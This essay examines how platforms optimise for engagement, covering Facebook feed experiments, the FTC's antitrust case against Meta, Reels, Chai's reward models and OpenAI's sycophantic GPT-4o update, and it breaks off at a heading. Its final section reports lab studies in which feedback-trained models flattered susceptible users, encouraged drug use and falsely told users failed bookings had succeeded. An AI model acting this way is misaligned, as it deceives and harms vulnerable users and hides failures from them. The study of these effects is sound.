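Several other Facebook experiments limited what the company did to raise engagement. The notification and clickbait results below are from Sigerson and colleagues, and the chronological ones are from Cunningham and colleagues. TechYes' *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile* reports that the last result came up at the antitrust trial.

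| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Sending only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts | About 0.4% fewer posts viewed after a month | More activity after two years |
| Mostly chronological feed | 3% less time after ten days (2018) | 20% less time on average over three months (2020) |
| A change that led users to share more original posts | Less time, fewer app opens and a lower MSI score | Not reported |

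The first two restraints benefited Facebook, as demoting tabloid-style videos benefited YouTube, but the chronological feed did not. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users used the platforms substantially less throughout.

No published test shows whether the refused extension of the downstream change would have benefited Facebook in the long run. Like the restraints that did, it would have demoted low-quality posts, but it would also have demoted many posts that people liked discussing. Zuckerberg's condition did not allow for a loss that might later reverse.

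Reversals of this kind are uncommon. At a workshop Sigerson and colleagues drew on, staff from 15 platforms mostly agreed that short and long tests show effects in the same direction, and that published examples exaggerate how often they disagree. Changes to quality and relevance were one of the main exceptions. Even without a reversal, a short test can understate an effect, as one would have at Pandora. Workshop participants put the half-life of ranking's effect on daily use at around a month. If the effect builds up smoothly, a one-week test captures about 15% of it.

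A firm that decides by short-run measures can also fool itself. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would go up, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity.

### Where rivals come in

In the accounts of the 2018 change, staff worried about people leaving Facebook but did not name a competitor they would leave for. TikTok arrived in the United States only that year, and Meta turned to recommended video in response later. Facebook still faced real pressure, because group chats were drawing away the posts it depended on, although some of those chats took place on Messenger and WhatsApp, which it owned. A monopolist whose users were losing interest might have made the same change.

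Competition is an equally weak explanation for the refusal in 2020. Zuckerberg considered whether Facebook's own MSI would fall, and Stepanov's account of the meeting does not mention losing users to another platform. If platforms had agreed to stop rewarding long chains of reshares, the answer might still have been the same, because Facebook would still have lost the comments.

Gauci and colleagues wanted Facebook's notification system to capture value that the old model missed, and they don't mention competitors. Other apps remained free to send as many notifications as they liked during the year-long test, and Facebook still ended up better off by sending fewer. It did this without any agreement with those apps, though it had to accept a loss for several months first.

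## Meta's response to TikTok

TikTok is mentioned repeatedly in the documents behind Meta's next big change, while the accounts of Facebook's 2018 feed change mention no rival. TikTok launched in the United States in 2018. On its main screen, software predicts what each viewer will want to see next and plays short videos from across the app, whether or not the viewer knows their creators. Meta added a close copy, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

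Most of the evidence comes from *FTC v. Meta*, an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe to help people keep up with friends. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market and that Meta has no monopoly in it. Meta therefore had a strong reason to present TikTok as a dangerous competitor, and the FTC had a reason to play down the threat. Boasberg had to decide only whether Meta is a monopolist now, not why its feeds changed.

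### From chosen accounts to almost any public post

In the early 2010s, Facebook and Instagram mostly showed people posts from their friends. Meta calls posts from accounts that a user has neither befriended nor followed "unconnected content," and Reels consists entirely of it. The court took these figures for US users from Meta's own breakdowns, mostly from January 2025:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
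|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Two-year change in the share of time on friends' content | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Two-year change in the share of time on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |

By early 2023, friends' content took up only about 22% of people's time on Facebook and about 11% on Instagram. The rest included content from celebrities and publishers that people follow, as well as from strangers. But people now spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which is also the most-used part of Facebook.

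The recommender's action space therefore grew enormously. With a million posts to choose from instead of 1,500, the number of possible ten-post feeds rises from about 10³¹ to about 10⁶⁰. More importantly, users no longer decide what goes into the pool. Someone tired of a cousin's posts could unfollow the cousin, and the system then had to choose from the remaining posts. A system that can draw on almost any public post doesn't have that limit. The data changed too, because the system relies more on what people have watched and less on whom they know. The objective seems to have changed much less, since Meta was already trying to get people to use its apps more.

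Building Reels required a large recommendation model, a new video player and tools for video creators. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. Reels also carried fewer ads than the older feeds, and TikTok estimated that the switch to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

### Time lost to TikTok

In 2019 Meta attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's year-over-year loss of user time to TikTok. A document for its board said that use of Meta's apps in the first half of 2020 was 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok, and that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising. Tom Alison, who became head of Facebook in 2021, testified that people were using the app less and that Meta mainly blamed "competitive pressure from TikTok."

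By May 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok had reduced the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7% overall, and by 17–26% among those who had TikTok. The two ranges are consistent if about a quarter of Facebook's users had TikTok at the time (4/17 and 7/26 are both close to 0.25). TikTok's US audience has since grown by about 80%, to more than 170 million people a month, so Boasberg thought the higher range was closer to its current effect.

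These are Meta's own estimates, but some predate the FTC's lawsuit. TikTok's documents are consistent with them and describe Reels as a "competitive response to TikTok" that aimed to win back young adults' time.

### What people open instead

Trends like these could have other causes, so the parties also looked at occasions when an app suddenly became unavailable. The court considered four:

| Event | Duration | What people did |
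|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| Indian ban on TikTok, 2020 | Measured over nine months | Spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 | Several hours | Turned mostly to TikTok, then YouTube |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 | About half a day | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the measurement |

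India's TikTok ban is the only one that lasted long enough for people to change their habits. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a "synthetic control," a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's use of the apps before the ban. In the synthetic control, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. In India, time on Instagram rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level, twice what the comparison predicted. But some of that increase may have come from Reels, which Instagram introduced in India days after the ban.

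When Meta's apps went down in 2021, Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's main competitor, gained less than a third as much user time as TikTok did. Reels was still new, so many of the people who turned to TikTok had presumably lost access to friends' posts and were watching strangers' videos instead. This doesn't show that the videos served the same purpose as the posts, since people whose friends were all on Instagram couldn't move them to Snapchat for an afternoon.

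During the US shutdown, many TikTok users went to one of Meta's apps, but the figures on which app gained more are puzzling. Boasberg wrote that Facebook received the largest share of the time people would have spent on TikTok, ahead of Instagram. Given the percentages in the table, that could only be true if Americans normally spent five to seven times as long on Facebook as on Instagram.

Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by List on 6,000 people. For four weeks, List only tracked how long they used each app on their phones. For the next four, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid the others a fixed weekly amount. People paid to cut back reduced their use of the app by about two-thirds. Excluding web browsers, YouTube gained the most time in both the Facebook and the Instagram groups.

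People already use YouTube so much that it would gain a lot of time even if they spread their freed hours over their apps in the usual proportions. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of phone time before the experiment. If an app took up 10% of a person's phone time and received 27% of the freed time, its ratio would be 2.7.

| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
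|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1. By this measure Facebook's closest substitute is Instagram, which Meta also owns, and Snapchat is nearly as close as YouTube. List also studied almost 50,000 people who let Meta record their phone use for 18 weeks. When they spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, YouTube was the app most likely to gain time, followed by TikTok.

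*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that List co-wrote, offers a reason for part of this pattern. It treats the time an app takes up as part of what the user gives up to use it. Its model predicts more switching to products that already take up much of people's time, as YouTube does.

*Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) objected that none of these studies tested a small, lasting decline in an app's quality, as the usual legal test for a market requires. It also noted that the reasoning of Meta's experts would make the game Candy Crush a closer substitute for Facebook than Snapchat is. Boasberg accepted that no study met the legal test but found that, taken together, their results were consistent.

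An independent experiment had more mixed results. For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) recruited 410 people, mostly through university lab pools, and tracked their Android phones for five weeks. Parental-control software blocked either Instagram or YouTube for one or two weeks. People without Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps and perhaps 10.4% more on messaging, but showed no clear increase on entertainment apps such as YouTube. People without YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps and no more on other entertainment apps.

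This is weaker evidence of rivalry between Instagram and YouTube than List's results are, though Aridor's sample was too small to measure switching between individual apps precisely. Aridor concluded that the market is probably wider than regulators assumed and narrower than technology companies claimed. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and their friends kept using the blocked app. If everyone had lost Instagram at once, groups of friends might have moved elsewhere together.

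The model of addictive platforms didn't settle whether time on TikTok came from other apps or from the rest of people's lives, but it evidently came from both. Meta estimated that Facebook users who adopted TikTok spent much less time on Facebook, but a 20% cut to half an hour a day would have freed only six minutes, so any further time on TikTok came from elsewhere. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), the published version of the blocking experiment, reports substantial switching to off-screen activities. In List's experiment, according to the FTC, 39% of the Facebook users reduced their total phone time. A new app can presumably increase total phone time, since some people use their phones less when they lose one.

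### Would Meta have done it anyway?

All this makes a good case that Meta and TikTok compete for people's time. It doesn't follow that TikTok caused Meta to widen its recommender's scope. The court listed six causes of the change, and TikTok was the fifth:

- Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people moved their conversations with friends into group chats.
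- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- AI became good enough to find interesting posts among millions.
- People's lists of friends went out of date.
- TikTok took users' time.
- Posting in public went out of fashion.

The first four causes also helped TikTok succeed. Two companies with the same technology and the same bored users might well have built similar products without watching each other. Meta was also running short of friends' posts to show. One internal presentation said it was "running out" of them and that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the reason. Another said that showing people more of these posts was "almost impossible" because public posting kept falling.

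The timing gives some support to this view. According to the FTC, the time each daily user spent on Facebook's main feed and Stories had largely levelled off by 2017, and the time spent on Instagram's equivalent by early 2018. TikTok was not yet a significant rival. Meta was also running out of Americans to sign up, so it needed more time from the users it had, and strangers had posted far more videos than any user's friends could. The YouTube outage in October 2018 then helped persuade Meta to invest billions of dollars in video, so Meta was responding to competition, but from a service that had existed since 2005.

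When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, people who had it spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. For someone who would otherwise spend half an hour a day on Instagram, 48% is about 14 extra minutes. The test can't show where those minutes came from. If, for example, ten came from TikTok and four from sleep, then without TikTok, Instagram might already have had the ten, and Reels would have raised its total only from 40 minutes to 44. That would still be a 10% gain, and the company celebrates gains of a fraction of one percent.

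A monopolist might have built Reels too, since a large enough increase in use could justify the spending. Boasberg treated the billions Meta spent on Reels as evidence of serious competition, but $4 billion was only about 2.5% of Meta's $161 billion in advertising revenue in 2024. Reels' lower ad load is better evidence of rivalry, because economic models often predict fewer ads where rivals are close. It is still ambiguous, because a new format may carry fewer ads while the company works out how to sell them.

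Competition seems to have determined when Meta acted and what it built. Alison and others blamed TikTok for falling use, and Reels came out within two years of TikTok's US launch. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable." Meta would have had less reason to copy one product so closely if it had been responding only to cheaper data and better AI.

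No similar company under less pressure offers a good comparison. India is not a good comparison either, even though Instagram launched Reels there after TikTok had gone and kept it. Meta designs its products for the whole world, and TikTok's former users in India were available to whichever app offered short videos first. Most plausibly, Meta would have moved towards strangers' videos anyway, and TikTok made it move sooner and faster, though this evidence doesn't show how much sooner.

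The experiments suggest that a platform losing users' time to a rival would choose wider recommendations over fewer ads because a better supply of videos wins back far more of that time. Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time there. Reels raised time on Instagram by almost seven times that percentage, and a similar test on Facebook had similar results.

### The FTC's opposite explanation

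The FTC argued that friends' content declined because Meta had too little competition. It said people had nowhere else to keep up with friends, so Meta could neglect friends' content without losing users. Executives wrote in early 2022 that sharing with friends was still a big asset but "we're not investing as much in it." A 2021 review listed friends' content among users' main complaints, and people said they wanted more of it. Facebook had also more than tripled the ad load in its main feed since 2014.

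The FTC compared Meta to the only supermarket in a town. If the supermarket starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but customers still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Similarly, TikTok could compete with Reels without giving people another place to see their friends' photos.

The court gave several answers:

- Friends were posting less, so Meta had less to show.
- Facebook increased friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, and in both cases the time they spent there hardly changed.
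- People were leaving for TikTok before Reels existed, so they were using it to replace an app that still showed a lot of friends' content.
- Instagram users with Reels spent less time on the main feed, which suggests that they found strangers' videos an acceptable replacement.
- Reels earned less than the older feeds, so a monopolist would have had no reason to force it on people who didn't want it.

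These answers are strong evidence against the claim that Meta hid friends' posts to save money or effort, but weaker evidence that people are better off. Boasberg described Meta as "giving its customers what they want" and gave more weight to what people did than to what they told surveys. But the Twitter audit and the models of business stealing both give reasons not to treat time spent as a measure of what people want. The 20% experiment has the same weakness. It shows that friends' posts had little effect on time spent, but it is little evidence of how much people valued those posts. It also could not test what a company that worked harder on friend sharing might have built.

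Boasberg left open the possibility that Meta's apps, though better than they were ten years ago, are still worse than they would be with more competition. Both explanations could also be partly right. The FTC accepted that Reels competes with TikTok for people who want short videos, so Meta could have had market power over friend sharing and still have widened its recommendations because of competition in video.

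### The appeal, and feeds of generated video

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Its spokesman said Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020," according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Boasberg had required proof of a monopoly at the time of trial. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports the agency's argument that the court should have looked at the market at the time the FTC sued. Boasberg had accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2020, the year Instagram launched Reels. If the FTC is right about that period, Meta had a monopoly in that market while it was responding to TikTok in a different one.

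The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports stronger enforcement, asked the appeals court to set aside the judgment and criticized the weight Boasberg had given to Meta's experiments on switching. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. In its August brief, Meta repeated that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still urging the court to revive the case in October.

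Meta has kept improving the models that choose among existing videos, as with its 2026 Reels release. In September 2025 it also launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. Five days later, OpenAI released Sora, an app with a similar feed.

In feeds like these, a person typically asks for a video, a model generates it, and a recommender decides who else sees it. The recommender has more videos to choose from but does much the same job as it does for Reels. Its scope would be much wider if it could have a new video generated for a particular viewer and learn from how long they watched. Zuckerberg's plan for a nearly infinite supply of personalized content suggests a move toward this. The two launches were close enough together to suggest a race, but no internal documents like those on Reels are public to show whether either company was responding to the other.

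## ChatGPT and companion chatbots: training on users' reactions

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its action space includes its tone, its advice, how readily it agrees, and whether it ends with another question. Suppose a recommender and a chatbot are both scored on whether a lonely user returns. The recommender has to find a post that will bring her back, while the chatbot can ask how her day went and bring up her answer the next evening.

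### Chai's four drafts

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's reactions to choose the chatbots' replies. The chatbot was a language model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. It wrote four drafts of every reply. A second model, called a reward model, scored the drafts, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

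The reward model learned from the app's own logs, which recorded whether the user wrote back and whether she pressed a button to get a different reply. Chai therefore didn't have to pay anyone to rate conversations. To see what such a score can favor, suppose a user writes that she has to go to bed. The drafts and numbers here are invented:

| Draft | Chance she writes back | Chance she doesn't ask for another reply | Chance of both |
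|---|---|---|---|
| "Good night." | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| "Sleep well. Tell me tomorrow how the interview went." | 0.45 | **0.97** | 0.44 |
| "Before you go, I have a secret to tell you." | 0.80 | 0.85 | **0.70** |
| "Don't leave me." | **0.85** | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A reward model that predicts whether she writes back gives the highest score to "Don't leave me." One that predicts whether she accepts the reply gives it to the draft about the interview, and one that predicts both gives it to the draft with the secret. The chatbot could end up keeping people up at night without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

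Chai tested these three kinds of reward model for thirty days against the same chatbot with no reward model, using groups of at least 10,000 new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined reward was clearly better than the one for writing back but not clearly better than the one for accepted replies. The changes are relative, so if 10% of new users would normally remain after a month, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

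Chai's reward model covered only the next message or two, while the people choosing between reward models considered the next month. The experiment didn't measure what happened to users outside the app. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back, and they take both as signs of a good chatbot. They say companies often want to raise retention, but they don't name a rival as the reason.

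### A thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to change the model itself, whereas Chai only filtered its chatbot's drafts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

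A small invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3*w*  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favors the flattering reply once *w*, the weight on ratings, exceeds one third. If three changes each raised *w* by 0.15, OpenAI could test each one separately and find it harmless, but together they would raise *w* from 0 to 0.45. OpenAI's report doesn't give the real weights.

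### Version HH

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in an A/B test of these, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

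The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off, according to a member who spoke to the Times. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own report describes a vaguer warning. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model "slightly off," but says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts say OpenAI launched HH because its test results were good.

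| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, version GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts rolling out HH |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes, and chief executive Sam Altman says it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| April 26–27 | Users complain about flattery; late on Sunday OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
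| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts putting everyone back on GG, which takes about a day |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer report and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

OpenAI used people's reactions both to train the model and, through an A/B test, to decide whether to launch it. An A/B test is a poor check on training that rewards pleasing replies, because a model that has learned to please will also do well in the test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

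In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may well be right, but a longer test would have revealed the problem with HH only if people tired of being flattered. Some might have, while others might have come to rely on the flattery and returned more often. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives figures that would settle this, and the complaints that led to the rollback came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal users."

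The rollback didn't get rid of sycophancy. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying," and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI returned to GG anyway because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. It publicly described the restored version as "more balanced," which was true only by comparison with HH.

HH was in general use for only about four days, so it can't account for most of the harm that people have since linked to ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

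OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who are doing badly may also use a chatbot more. Controlled studies that train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for approval better isolate the reward's effect.

### What OpenAI changed

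OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. The change strengthens human checks, though OpenAI still judges whether it is following the rule. OpenAI announced the change within a week of the rollback, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

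In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares more about whether people get done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. By this standard, someone who gets a lab result explained and leaves after two minutes counts as a success, which she wouldn't under a target for time spent. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

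However, OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits were one of the measures on which HH had done well. They may be a fair sign of quality for a search engine like Bing, but people can return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and a count of visits doesn't show which.

OpenAI then released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. It became the default model in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI sampled conversations after the launch and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000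 people, and heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Without the same figures for GPT-4o, it is unclear how much GPT-5 helped.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

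Turley's message mentions both competition and the safer model's weak appeal. It links rivalry to the disadvantage of restraining a system more directly than any of the internal messages from YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. It doesn't show that users were leaving for more flattering rivals, or that OpenAI trained its models differently afterwards.

OpenAI relaxed some limits that month. Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and it let people choose a personality such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly." It also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after employees became worried about people's attachment to Replika, a companion app built on its technology. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so most of the lost business was Replika's. By 2025 such limits could lose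 OpenAI its own users, though Altman said it was relaxing them because the risks had fallen.

At the beginning of December, Altman declared a "code red," about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3. Newsday reported that his memo asked for more work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, presented the code red as an ordinary way to make a busy company focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*), though it could also have been a response to Google.

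Speed and reliability are fairly harmless ways to compete. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster chatbot can raise engagement without changing what it writes. Personalization has benefits too, but it is riskier because it gives the system more data on each person. OpenAI had also reported in May that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

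The code red also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, as the model of two rival channels would predict, but OpenAI announced its first ad tests only about six weeks later.

Neither alert can explain the April update, which came out about six months before Code Orange and seven before code red. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI before then. Turley had begun tracking ChatGPT's use in early 2023, which some colleagues found strange at a research lab. OpenAI was competing with Google by April 2025, but neither account of the launch decision mentions a rival. Even without rivals, OpenAI would have wanted people to come back and subscribe.

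### Advertisements beside the answers

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It had published its limits the month before in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a label.
- Advertisers do not see conversations.
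- During the test, OpenAI shows no ads to people it believes are under 18, and none near health, mental health or politics.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than a dollar per user per year, far below Meta's $17 per daily user per quarter. But ChatGPT's ad business is growing quickly. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and ads in 89 countries.

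EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how a learning system also uses the conversation to choose ads. Software turns the conversation into search queries to find possible matches, and a specially trained language model interprets the chat to suggest candidate ads. Other checks assess relevance and likely engagement, and an auction sets the ads' placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to each ad. All of this runs separately from the model that answers the user.

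The separation blocks the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel paid, but it doesn't block a less direct one. Ad revenue still depends on how many people come back and how many messages they send, so a version of the answering model that increases return visits also creates more room for ads. OpenAI could end up favoring such a version, without any ad influencing an answer, if it counted return visits when deciding which model to launch. Its promise about time spent doesn't rule that out.

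The rule against ads near mental health topics weakens this incentive for companion-style use. ChatGPT can't show ads in a conversation about loneliness, so advertisers mostly pay to appear in conversations about shopping. But someone who opens ChatGPT every night for company may well also ask it which kitchen knives to buy, and that conversation can carry an ad.

John Battelle, who writes about the search business, found OpenAI's promises familiar from the early days of Google and Facebook. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he objects to a sentence in which OpenAI says it will "support additional formats, objectives and buying models." The first ads appeared below the answers. In October OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that outside ad-buying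 software now helps fill empty slots. The system has more formats and more ads to choose from, as Battelle expected, but these changes don't break the promise to keep ads out of the answers.

### Written principles and lawsuits

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to what people want alongside honesty, care, human agency and avoiding harm. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks its models to consider what a user might think after more reflection. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

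The Spec states an aim, but its effect depends on what OpenAI rewards and which tests a model must pass. OpenAI released HH even though the version of the Spec in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy.

Other companies' public statements have the same limitation. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Such documents describe the behavior a company wants, but not how much users' ratings or return visits count in training and launch decisions. Chai's 2023 paper is more specific about its reward than OpenAI's reports are. Without comparable details from Google, Anthropic and Meta, outsiders can't check whether the companies under the most competitive pressure rely most on users' reactions.

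Lawsuits may reveal some of this. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had sued the company in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta. The eight suits rely on state consumer protection laws, which apply to adults as well as children, unlike the rules some governments have made for minors who use companion chatbots.

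The states suing OpenAI argue that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI disputes these allegations. In its 2025 report, OpenAI concedes that it added a reward that can favor agreeable answers and launched the result because users liked it, but describes this as a mistake that it quickly reversed.

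OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company." A defendant would naturally say that, but OpenAI would also have good reason to mean it if, as Turley's message suggests, a safer chatbot puts it at a disadvantage against rivals.

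## Laboratory tests of language models trained to win approval

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of rewarding a model for users' approval on its own, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined that reward with other changes. Most of these experiments use other language models in place of users. This costs little and puts nobody at risk, but the results depend on how well those models imitate people.

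### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such an experiment months before the GPT-4o update. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. They had simulated users rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained it to make well-rated replies more likely, and repeated the cycle.

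Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs to do so. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model told users their flight was booked, because users couldn't see the tool and gave bad ratings when they heard about errors.

Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

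The following invented approval rates show why training would pick out such a small group:

| What the model does | Most users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

In an A/B test, the last policy would score 1.4 points higher than the first. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

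Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

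### Two pitches and twenty shoppers

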